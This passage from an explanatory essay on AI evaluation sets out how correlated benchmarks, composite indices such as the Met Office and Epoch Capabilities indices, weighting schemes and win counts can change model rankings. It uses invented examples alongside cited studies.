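The 90% figure is harder to interpret because it depends on which targets the researchers included. GraphCast's losses are mostly in the stratosphere. Leaving out the 50 hPa level raises its share of significant wins from 89.9% to 96.9%, and also leaving out 100 hPa raises it to 99.7%. These figures imply that GraphCast was significantly better on almost none of the 100 targets at 50 hPa. GraphCast also makes predictions at higher levels that the comparison left out, and including them would probably have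 lowered the share. The percentage is less informative than the statement that GraphCast was better nearly everywhere in the lower atmosphere and worse in the stratosphere.

A count of wins also doesn't show how large they were. For geopotential height at 500 hPa, GraphCast's error was about 7–14% lower, a large improvement by the standards of an ECMWF upgrade. The targets exclude rainfall because its reference data have known biases. RMSE favours smooth forecasts, so Lam and colleagues checked whether that alone explained GraphCast's wins. When they smoothed both models' forecasts by the best amount for each, GraphCast still won on 88% of targets.

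### Shared test items and shared abilities

Metrics can be correlated because they use the same test items or because they measure related abilities. The first affects statistical significance, and the second affects how much of a model's ability the table covers.

Suppose evaluators use the same 500 coding tasks to measure whether a model's programs run and whether they give the right answers. If the tasks suit Model A, it will probably do better on both metrics. The two significance tests are then not independent, and N is less than two. GraphCast's targets also share errors, because they all come from the same forecasts. An evaluator can measure this dependence by taking the difference between the two models' scores on each task and correlating the differences on one metric with those on the other.

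By contrast, the invented metrics for coding and software repair use different tasks, so a lucky selection of tasks for one doesn't affect the other. But a model that is good at one is usually good at the other, because both require programming. An evaluator can measure this by correlating many models' scores on the two benchmarks. This correlation doesn't lower the significance threshold for A and B, because all six invented metrics have separate test items and N is still six. It does mean that A's leads in coding and software repair are evidence more of one strength than of two separate ones.

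Related metrics can also be useful because they can be pooled. If the evaluators had decided in advance to pool the two programming benchmarks, only A would have solved 105 of the tasks and only B would have solved 70, which gives z = 35/√175 = 2.65. A's lead in programming would then have narrowly passed the threshold for five metrics, which is 2.57. Pooling the benchmarks after seeing the results wouldn't be valid, because evaluators could try many combinations until one passed.

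A common formula estimates how many uncorrelated metrics would cover as much variety as the correlated ones in a table. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies it to AI benchmarks:

effective number of metrics = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_K²)

Here K is the number of metrics, and the λs are the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation between models lies along one independent direction. If the metrics are all uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the formula gives K. If they are all perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue is K, the rest are 0 and the formula gives 1.

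Suppose that, across many models, coding and software repair have a correlation of 0.8 and the other four invented metrics are uncorrelated with any other metric. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 1.8, 0.2 and four 1s, so the effective number of metrics is 6² / (1.8² + 0.2² + 4) = 36/7.28 ≈ 4.9.

The result isn't a literal count. If coding and software repair were perfectly correlated, the table would contain five distinct metrics, but the formula would give 4.5. Using 4.9 as N in the Šidák correction would also be a mistake here, because the correlation comes from shared abilities, not from shared test items.

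### How many abilities do benchmarks measure?

Real capability benchmarks are much more strongly correlated than the ones in that example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. (A rank correlation compares the order of the models instead of their scores.) The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If the four capability metrics in the invented table all had correlations of 0.73 with each other, and the two refusal metrics were uncorrelated with everything, the effective number of metrics would be 2.9.

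Part of this correlation comes from the choice of models. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so if two benchmarks both include models from across those years, their scores will correlate even if they measure unrelated abilities. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose models span a wide range of release dates tend to have higher correlations for this reason.

Researchers have tried to find out how many underlying abilities are needed to explain the scores. One method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, called the first component, and then further components that explain what remains. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI reports that the first component explains about half of the variation. The second is barely distinguishable from noise.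 Models score high on it if they are good at tasks with many steps but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the five highest scorers are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

In other studies, the first dimension explains a larger share of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac found a figure of about 66% in an earlier study of 591 models.

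Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two dimensions explain more than 90% of the variation. That figure comes from small sets of models with complete results. The set with the most benchmarks had 13 but only six models, and six models can differ in at most five independent directions however many tests they take. Stronger evidence comes from their prediction experiment, in which they hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were best with two dimensions, with a typical error of 4.6 points.

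An error of 4.6 points is small when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but A and B are within 5 points of each other on every metric. A few dimensions can therefore describe most of the differences between AI models in general without helping anyone choose between two similar ones.

The number of dimensions also depends on the statistical method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis, when used to look for common abilities, assumes that benchmark scores contain no measurement error. Factor analysis separates what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each one. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses four abilities that are allowed to correlate. This can be consistent with the studies that found one dominant dimension, because if each of four abilities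 had a correlation of 0.8 with the others, the first principal component would explain 85% of their variation.

The reason the scores move together is also disputed. Epoch AI suggests that models may have a single underlying ability that improves all their scores, or that developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. It sees the distinct profile of the Claude models as weak evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, good results on familiar benchmarks are a poor guide to how a model will perform on a kind of task that no developer has worked on.

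A single component may now explain less of the variation among models than it used to. In Krakauer's analysis, the first component of four benchmarks explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models specialised in reasoning. The later group contains just four models, so the analysis would need to be repeated with more models before the drop could be treated as a finding.

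### Safety scores that track capability

Some safety metrics mostly measure capability again, so adding them can make a table look broader than it is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term to mean presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. They calculated a capability score for each model from the first principal component of 12 benchmarks, then measured its rank correlation with a range of safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer. The table shows four of their results for up to 26 chat models.

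| Safety benchmark | Meaning of a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Few errors on questions written to mislead models | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | High ratings for replies in conversation | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts designed to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Little knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −0.88 |

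About half of the safety benchmarks were closely related to capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so ANLI and MT-Bench were at least as close to general capability as most capability tests are to one another. A developer could improve either score by training a larger model, without any safety work. The result for jailbreaks is less certain, because with 26 models a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could easily come from chance.

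A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. More capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes, which benefits users whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve some safety properties, but they argue that safety researchers should then concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve. They also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. They recommend reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark, which would let readers see how much the benchmark adds to a table.

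Later benchmarks have tried to separate the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, since a model can be wrong without lying. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, and finds that this tendency correlates only weakly with their Arena ratings.

Metrics from the same test can differ in how closely they track general capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge in *Safety, or Just Capability?* R-Judge asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide whether each was safe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that the model correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16 with MMLU.

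That second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested, and it fell as they added more. Another early result disappeared with more models. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents (correlation −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A researcher who compares many pairs of benchmarks on a handful of models is therefore likely to find a strong relationship that isn't real.

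Safety benchmarks also correlate less with each other than capability benchmarks do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for refusal, bias and safety detection often had correlations near or below zero with others meant to measure the same thing. This may be because safety has many parts, and the paper doesn't treat it as evidence that the benchmarks are badly made. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found the opposite, that different kinds of aligned behaviour form one general factor. But it measured them all in a single evaluation, and the shared design could make the scores correlate more than they would across separate benchmarks. A's lead in coding is reasonable evidence of how it would do on another coding test, but until researchers resolve this disagreement, B's lower rate of harmful answers is weak evidence of how it would do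 on another safety test.

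## Can the scores be combined into one number?

A composite index combines many metrics into one number. To build one, an evaluator rescales the metrics so that their units are comparable, gives each a weight, and adds the results. A different choice at any of these steps can change which model ranks first.

### Two averages, two winners

The simplest index is a plain average. Two of the six invented metrics count failures, so we have to flip them first. Model A answers 1.2% of harmful requests, for example, so it handles the other 98.8% correctly. The averages are:

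Model A: (64 + 55 + 70 + 81 + 98.8 + 96) / 6 = 77.5

Model B: (60 + 50 + 75 + 80 + 99.4 + 95) / 6 = 76.6

A leads by 0.9 points. But if we average the skill scores, which give the share of the older model's errors that each new model removes, B is slightly ahead:

Model A: (0.280 + 0.250 + 0.250 + 0.208 + 0.400 + 0.200) / 6 = 0.265

Model B: (0.200 + 0.167 + 0.375 + 0.167 + 0.700 + 0.000) / 6 = 0.268

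Both calculations use equal weights and differ only in scale. In the first average, B's lead on harmful requests is 0.6 points, which has little effect beside gaps of 4 or 5 points in coding, software repair and mathematics. Measured as skill, the same lead is 0.30, the largest gap in the table. Equal weights don't give metrics equal influence on the ranking, because a metric's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the gap between the models' scores.

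Another common method, min–max rescaling, gives the worst model in a group 0 and the best 1 on each metric. When the group is A, B and the older model, A averages 0.87 and B averages 0.70. Much of that gap comes from harmless requests, where A refuses 4% and the other two refuse 5%. B ties for last, so it scores 0 and A scores 1, although they differ by only one percentage point. If the older model had refused 10% of harmless requests, B's average would have been 0.84 without any change in B.

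Chance alone could explain either of the first two leads. A's lead of 0.9 points has a standard error of about 0.9, based on the invented counts of items on which A and B disagree. B's lead of 0.003 has a standard error of about 0.05, even if we treat the older model's scores as exact. Averaging often makes a comparison more precise, but here A's gains and B's gains cancel while the random errors accumulate.

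### The Met Office's global index

The UK's national weather service, the Met Office, has published every weight in its index of global forecasts. The Met Office's *Global NWP Index documentation* (2010) (NWP stands for numerical weather prediction) starts with the RMSE for four variables, three regions and five lead times, from one day to five. Each error becomes a skill score against persistence, the forecast that nothing will change:

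skill = 1 − (forecast RMSE)² / (persistence RMSE)²

If a forecast's RMSE is half that of persistence, its skill is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Without the squares it would be 0.50.

The weights add up to 100. This table totals them across the five lead times.

| Variable | Northern hemisphere | Tropics | Southern hemisphere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure at sea level | 32 | 0 | 16 | 48 |
| Height at 500 hPa | 12 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
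| Wind at 250 hPa | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Wind at 850 hPa | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 56 | 16 | 28 | 100 |

The Met Office chose these weights to reflect its "agreed mission", not the size of each region. The tropics, which here extend to 20 degrees either side of the equator, cover about a third of the Earth's surface but have 16% of the weight. One-day forecasts have 53%. Of the 60 possible combinations of variable, region and lead time, 38 have no weight.

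After adding up the weighted scores for a month, the Met Office converts the result to a scale with no upper limit, averages the last 36 months, and sets the value for 31 March 2000 to 100. A reading of 110 is therefore relative to that date and does not mean that errors are 10% smaller. The average includes every season three times, so an unusually easy winter has little effect. But a year after an upgrade, two thirds of the months in the average still come from the old version, so the index is better for tracking long-term progress than for deciding on upgrades.

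Another organisation could reasonably choose very different weights. The Developmental Testbed Center's *General Operations (GO) Index Description* describes an index designed for the US Air Force. This index covers forecasts up to 48 hours ahead and compares one configuration of a forecast model with another, instead of with persistence. Dew point, a measure of humidity, has 42% of the weight, but the Met Office's index leaves it out. Pressure at sea level has about 11%, compared with 48% in the Met Office's index. An upgrade that improved pressure forecasts and worsened humidity forecasts could easily raise one index and lower the other.

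### Ranks instead of raw errors

Skill scores depend on the baseline, and their spread varies from one metric to another. Hoffman, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Progress in Forecast Skill at Three Leading Global Operational NWP Centers*, avoided both problems by replacing each score with its rank in a reference sample of scores of the same kind. They compared ECMWF, the Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) from 2015 to 2017, using about 840 scores a day for each centre. The formula is

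normalised score = (rank − ½) / n

where n is the size of the reference sample and rank 1 is the worst score. Suppose a five-day wind forecast has a smaller error than 800 of the 1,000 in its sample. Its rank is 801, so its normalised score is about 0.80. The average over the whole sample is always exactly 0.5, whatever the units, and Hoffman and colleagues then take plain averages of these normalised scores.

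The reference sample determines what the average measures. A high average means that a centre is better than the others if the sample contains all three centres, but only that its forecasts are good by its own standards if each centre has its own sample.

Hoffman and colleagues used the second kind of sample to measure upgrades. On 11 May 2016, NCEP changed how its system combines observations with earlier forecasts to estimate the current weather. The system's average score rose by 7.37 percentage points, the largest gain from any upgrade in the study. This means that a typical score after the upgrade beat about 7 more in every 100 scores from the reference sample than a typical score before it, not that errors fell by 7.37%.

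These estimates compare scores from different periods, so changes in the weather affect them. A Met Office upgrade in November 2016 appeared to add 4.75 points, but the Met Office's scores had already begun to rise, probably because forecasts improve every northern autumn. An NCEP upgrade in January 2015 appeared to lower the score by 4.12 points, but the study included only two weeks of forecasts from before the upgrade. The gain in May 2016 is more convincing because the scores visibly jumped, though a paired trial, with both versions run on the same dates, would have measured it better.

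Ranks don't show how much worse one forecast is than another. A forecast slightly worse than all the others in the sample gets the same score as a disastrous one would, since either would come last. Hoffman and colleagues checked their results with min–max scores, adjusted to have the same average and spread as the ranks, and found only small differences in most cases. They also corrected for repetition among the seven lead times, using the formula that Krakauer applied to AI benchmarks, and found that the seven carried about as much information as 3.3 independent ones.

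ECMWF came first in the combined result. NCEP finished only slightly ahead of the Met Office, even though the Met Office was good at geopotential height and weak at temperature, and NCEP was the opposite.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Two AI indices in use in late 2026 take opposite approaches to setting weights. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chooses a small set of benchmarks and sets each weight by hand. Version 5.0.1 of its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from November 2026, lists nine tests in four categories worth 25% each.

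| Category | Test | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a command line | 10% |
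| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks at a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 | Hard physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

Eight of the tests already produce percentages. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess, which Artificial Analysis rescales:

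rescaled score = (Elo − 500) / 2,000, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

A rating of 1,000 becomes 25% and a rating of 1,500 becomes 50%, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 5 points to the test score. The test has a weight of 15%, so the gain adds 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 points to the index. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, the same gain would have added 1.5 points to the index with the same published weight.

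The index went through nine versions in 2026, and version 5.0, in October, removed four tests and added three. A change in grading can also move the scores, which rose slightly in August when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade answers. The rankings stayed largely the same. Claude Opus 5 was then first with 63, but that score can't be compared with one from version 5.0, because the tests are different. Replacing tests is still useful, because a test that every model passes can't show which is better.

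A total can also hide large differences between categories. Raschka gives Mistral Large 4 a total of 26.0 and lists beside it the category scores, which range from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work.

Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indices for professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each capability by how often it appears in a field's tasks. In finance and accounting, for example, multi-step work with tools gets 30% and business knowledge gets 25%. These weights are easier to defend than four equal weights because someone could check them against the work accountants do.

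### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimates its index from the pattern of scores, without setting weights by hand. It assumes that each model has one underlying ability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them with an equation from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

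C is the model's capability (its index value), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor*, which uses the index as an example, explains that a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to differences in capability near that level and insensitive elsewhere. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the benchmark is sensitive over a wider range of capability, but less so.

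An invented example shows how the equation links tests of different difficulty. An easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model X takes only the easy test and scores 73%. Model Y takes only the hard one and scores 27%. Rearranging the equation gives

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

so X has a capability of 130 + 10 = 140 and Y has one of 150 − 10 = 140. Their percentages differ by 46 points, but the index treats them as equal. The difficulties themselves come from models that have taken both tests.

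Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the current index. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so new results can slightly change the index of a model that nobody has retested, by changing the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks. The fit also gives each model a 90% interval, which contains the true value with 90% probability if the assumptions are right.

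This method still depends on which benchmarks people choose. If Epoch AI added ten coding benchmarks and nothing else, the common ability that best explained the scores would probably become more like coding ability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model can have a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

### What a ten-point gain means

The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so ten points is half the distance between those two models. The gain in percentage points depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI gives two examples with a difficulty of 145.4:

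| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at 140 | Expected score at 150 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | 20 points |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | 47 points |

On a given benchmark, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds (the ratio of success to failure) by the same factor anywhere on the scale. That factor is e^(10α), which is about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI. Epoch AI calls the scale linear and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

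Scores from an earlier version of the index show that two equal steps can look very different. OTIS Mock AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems, and FrontierMath is much harder.

| Model | Index | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (with extended reasoning) | 140.6 | 69% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

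In these figures from Epoch AI, the first step of about ten points added 62 percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME, the easier test, and 6 on FrontierMath, the harder one. The second step added 18 on both. Progress therefore appears to slow sharply if measured only by OTIS Mock AIME, but to speed up if measured only by FrontierMath.

Ten points also represent months of progress. Epoch AI found that the highest index score among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Ten points take about nine months at that rate, and 20 months at the 6 points a year of other models. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon,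 so ten points would correspond to tasks four times as long.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals between scores come from modelling assumptions, as they do in IQ tests. The objection is sound, because the intervals depend on the S-shaped curve. A different family of curves could stretch one part of the scale and fit almost as well. The scores are still good evidence of the order of the models. The essay also suggests that the acceleration in 2024, which appears in both the Epoch index and METR's time horizon, could come from a measurement flaw that the two share. The agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker evidence of faster progress than it appears.

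A single ability also leaves out differences between models with the same index. In Epoch AI's earlier data, Grok 3 and one configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an index of 138.07 but scored 56% and 36% on OTIS Mock AIME. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single ability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The extra detail makes the fit less stable. Four of the ten fitting runs settled on a different solution, which moved some forecast dates by months or years.

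### Metrics that repeat each other

Coding and software repair both need programming ability, so the invented table arguably counts that ability twice. We can keep both metrics but have them share one weight, so that each gets a tenth and the other four get a fifth each. A's average skill stays at 0.265, but B's rises from 0.268 to 0.285 because B's skill is low on both coding and software repair.

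Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, set out general rules for sharing weight. They argue that adding many similar tasks to a benchmark shouldn't change its outcome, because the copies would otherwise favour models that do well on the original. Every task should keep some weight, and nearly identical tasks should have nearly equal weights. A small change to a task should change the weights only slightly. Adding a near-copy should affect only the weights of tasks close to it, so a second coding test should take weight from the first, not from a mathematics test.

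Merging all pairs above some level of similarity would break the rule about small changes, since a slight edit could push a pair over the cut-off and halve its weight. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) solves this by averaging over every possible cut-off. Suppose metrics more than a distance of 1 apart are unrelated, and coding and software repair are 0.3 apart. For the 30% of cut-offs below that distance, all six metrics are separate and have a sixth of the weight each. For the other 70%, the two programming metrics share a fifth, and the other four have a fifth each. On average, each programming metric has a weight of 0.3/6 + 0.7/10 = 0.12, and each of the others has 0.3/6 + 0.7/5 = 0.19. B's average skill is then 0.280, between the results for no sharing and full sharing.

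The method needs a measure of distance, and Berriaud and colleagues leave that choice to the user. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, compare written descriptions of the benchmarks, which a language model converts into lists of numbers. They then count how crowded each benchmark's neighbourhood is and divide its weight by that density:

density of i = Σ e^(−d² / 2h²), weight of i = 1 / density of i

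The sum runs over all benchmarks, including i. The distance from i to each one is d, and h sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A benchmark with no neighbours has a density of 1 and keeps its full weight. Two identical benchmarks with no other neighbours each have a density of 2, so each gets half the full weight.

Lin and Lin tested this on 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations. They fitted a curve for each benchmark, much as Epoch AI does, and then added copies of some benchmarks with identical scores. Adding four complete copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights and 0.63 places with density weights. Neither shift is large in a list of 354, but a model near the top could gain or lose first place.

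The weights made almost no difference to prediction. Lin and Lin withheld whole families of benchmarks and checked how well the ranking from the rest matched the order of models on the withheld ones. The rank correlation was about 0.80 with either density weights or equal weights. Using all the available benchmarks instead of a selection of ten made more difference, raising the correlation by about 0.035. The small effect of the weights fits the earlier evidence that capability benchmarks rise and fall together, since most reasonable weightings of such scores will give a similar order. Density weights mainly protect a ranking from duplicates.

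If half of a company's work is programming, counting it as two of six equal metrics already gives it too little weight, and making those two metrics share weight would reduce it further. Distances based on correlations between scores can also mislead, because a metric full of random error correlates with nothing and would look like a valuable independent measurement. Safety metrics would be particularly hard to weight this way because they often correlate weakly with each other, and an evaluator would first have to find out whether that came from distinct kinds of safety or from noise.

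### Missing scores

Few models have results on every benchmark. Lin and Lin's collection covers 148 benchmarks but has only 10.3% of the possible scores. Averaging the available scores favors models tested on easier benchmarks. If Model B's developer published only its scores on mathematics and harmful requests, B's plain average would rise from 76.6 to 87.2. Those are the only two metrics on which Model A does worse than B, but leaving them out would lower A's average from 77.5 to 74.0, because A's 98.8% on harmful requests is its highest score.

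Some evaluators replace each missing score with the benchmark's average. This can make a model with few results look closer to average than it may be. In Lin and Lin's larger test, a first principal component calculated after filling in missing scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the withheld benchmarks. A similar single-factor method that used only the observed scores reached 0.78.

Fitting an ability for each model, as Epoch AI does, works better because it accounts for which tests each model took. The method still needs enough informative results, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A score near 0% or 100% gives little information about how far the model's ability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty. The fitted abilities will still be too high if developers publish only their best results, so Epoch AI adds results from its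 own tests and from independent leaderboards, whatever the outcome.

Missing scores can also undo the correction for redundancy. Suppose coding and software repair each have half a weight and a developer reports only coding. Programming then has half as much influence on that model's combined score as it has on other models' scores. Lin and Lin found that this could make density weights less stable than equal ones. In their controlled tests, calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks reported for it removed the problem.

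Missing data can matter even when a single organisation runs everything. When a fault stops the Met Office's normal run, customers receive a backup forecast that is 12 hours older, but the index leaves that forecast out. The index therefore measures the quality of the forecast model and misses the effect of these failures on the service customers receive.

### Sensitivity to the choices

No set of weights is uniquely right, so an evaluator can recalculate the index with other weights and see whether the order changes. Suppose harmful requests have a weight of w and the other five metrics share the rest equally. On skill scores, B leads A when w is above 16%, so B is only just ahead under equal weighting, where w is 16.7%. On the plain percentages, B leads only when w is above 67%. The choice of scale matters more here than any modest change in the weights.

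When a collection contains many benchmarks, the combined score also depends on whether each metric or each benchmark counts equally. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) measures how AI models affect people's wellbeing, using 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. A benchmark that supplied 200 of those metrics would have about 25% of the weight if every metric counted equally, but about 4% if every benchmark did. The score also depends on the mix of metrics. The ten models tested showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Giving the two kinds equal weight produces a combined score of 60.9%, while giving desirable behaviour three quarters of the weight produces 64.8%. The paper examines how different weights and selections of benchmarks affect its comparisons, and its public site lets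 readers trace each total back to the metrics and conversations behind it.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, show how far a ranking can move when several choices change together. They used 80 tasks to evaluate 26 small models, each trained on text in Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. Their options for rescaling were:

- none, which keeps the raw score;
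- baseline rescaling, in which guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1;
- min–max rescaling, from the worst score to the best;
- z-scores, which subtract the average score on a task and divide by the standard deviation.

They also compared a direct average of all tasks with an average of the category averages, which gives a category with ten tasks the same weight as one with two.

Two scoring setups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. One used baseline rescaling and category averages, and the other used z-scores and a direct average of the tasks. They disagreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of models, which gives a Kendall rank correlation of −0.6 (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order). The model that came first in one setup came last in the other. A developer using these results to choose training data could have picked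 the best collection of text or the worst, depending on the setup.

The two setups also differed in how they presented the questions and scored the answers, so rescaling and averaging may explain only part of the reversal. The models had the same design and differed only in their training text, so their scores were close and their ranking could easily change. The ranking of a strong model and a weak one would be much more stable.

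Qian and colleagues suggest choosing a setup in which scores rise as a model trains for longer, the best model does clearly better than guessing, and the order of the models doesn't keep changing from one point in training to the next. These are useful checks on noise, but a setup can pass them all and still give too much weight to tasks that a particular user doesn't care about.

### Should evaluators publish an index?

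The best argument for an index is that some questions need one. Most AI benchmarks become too easy within about three years, so following progress over a decade requires an index that connects old benchmarks to new ones. Combining scores can also reveal small changes that are hard to see in separate metrics. Hoffman and colleagues could see the 2016 US upgrade in their summary, though progress was barely visible in the individual scores.

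Readers who see only a table of scores will also weight the metrics, probably without noticing. They may pay most attention to the first row or the one with the largest gap. Published weights can at least be criticised. For example, a reader of the Met Office's table can easily object that the tropics deserve more than 16%. An evaluator who fixes the weights before seeing the results also can't choose a favourable metric afterwards.

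However, a total makes readers more likely to ignore the individual scores, and its decimal places suggest more precision than the choices used to calculate it can support. ECMWF has avoided a weighted index for its forecasts because such an index could distort priorities. If a team knows that sea-level pressure has 48% of the weight, it has a reason to work on pressure first, even if users need other improvements more.

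An index seems worth publishing for long-term trends and for large groups of models, provided that the separate scores and the weights appear with it. It is a poor way to choose between two close models. If one model dominates another, every index with positive weights that consistently rewards better scores will rank the dominant model higher, which is why Model A and Model B both beat the older model under all the methods above. When neither model dominates, as with A and B, the order depends on how large a loss on one metric a gain on another can offset, and whoever builds the index must decide that before calculating it.

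## Can models be ranked by counting wins?

A composite index can put either Model A or Model B first, depending on how the evaluator rescales the metrics. Ranking the models on each metric separately avoids the need to rescale. For speed and accuracy, we only need to know which model was faster and which was more accurate, not how many seconds are worth one percentage point of accuracy.

Counting wins is useful when metrics have little in common, as in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a testing system that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in November 2022. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) lists HELM's original metrics as accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. These seven have no obvious common unit, and early HELM leaderboards ranked models by how often they beat each other.

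### Three ways to count

The table applies three common rules to the invented comparison. A tie counts as half a win.

| Rule | Calculation | Model A | Model B | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | One model beats another if it is ahead on more metrics | Beats both | Beats the older model | Loses to both |
| Average rank, or Borda count | Average position across the metrics (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.75 | 2.92 |
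| Mean win rate | Average share of the other models beaten on each metric | 83% | 63% | 4% |

Average rank and mean win rate always give the same order when every model has a score on every metric. With m models,

mean win rate = (m − average rank) / (m − 1)

For A, this is (3 − 1.33)/2 = 0.83.

All three rules put A first, because A is ahead of B on four metrics and behind on two. But two of A's four wins are in coding and software repair, which both measure programming. If the evaluator merged them, A would win 3–2, and adding a second mathematics test on which B led would then produce a tie. Ranks remove the problem of scale, but the evaluator still has to choose which metrics to include.

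### Majorities that form a cycle

Pairwise majority can fail to produce a ranking at all. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found an example in HELM's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, had given every model the same simple prompts, so the scores are comparable. These are the results for three older models on Formal Logic:

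| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

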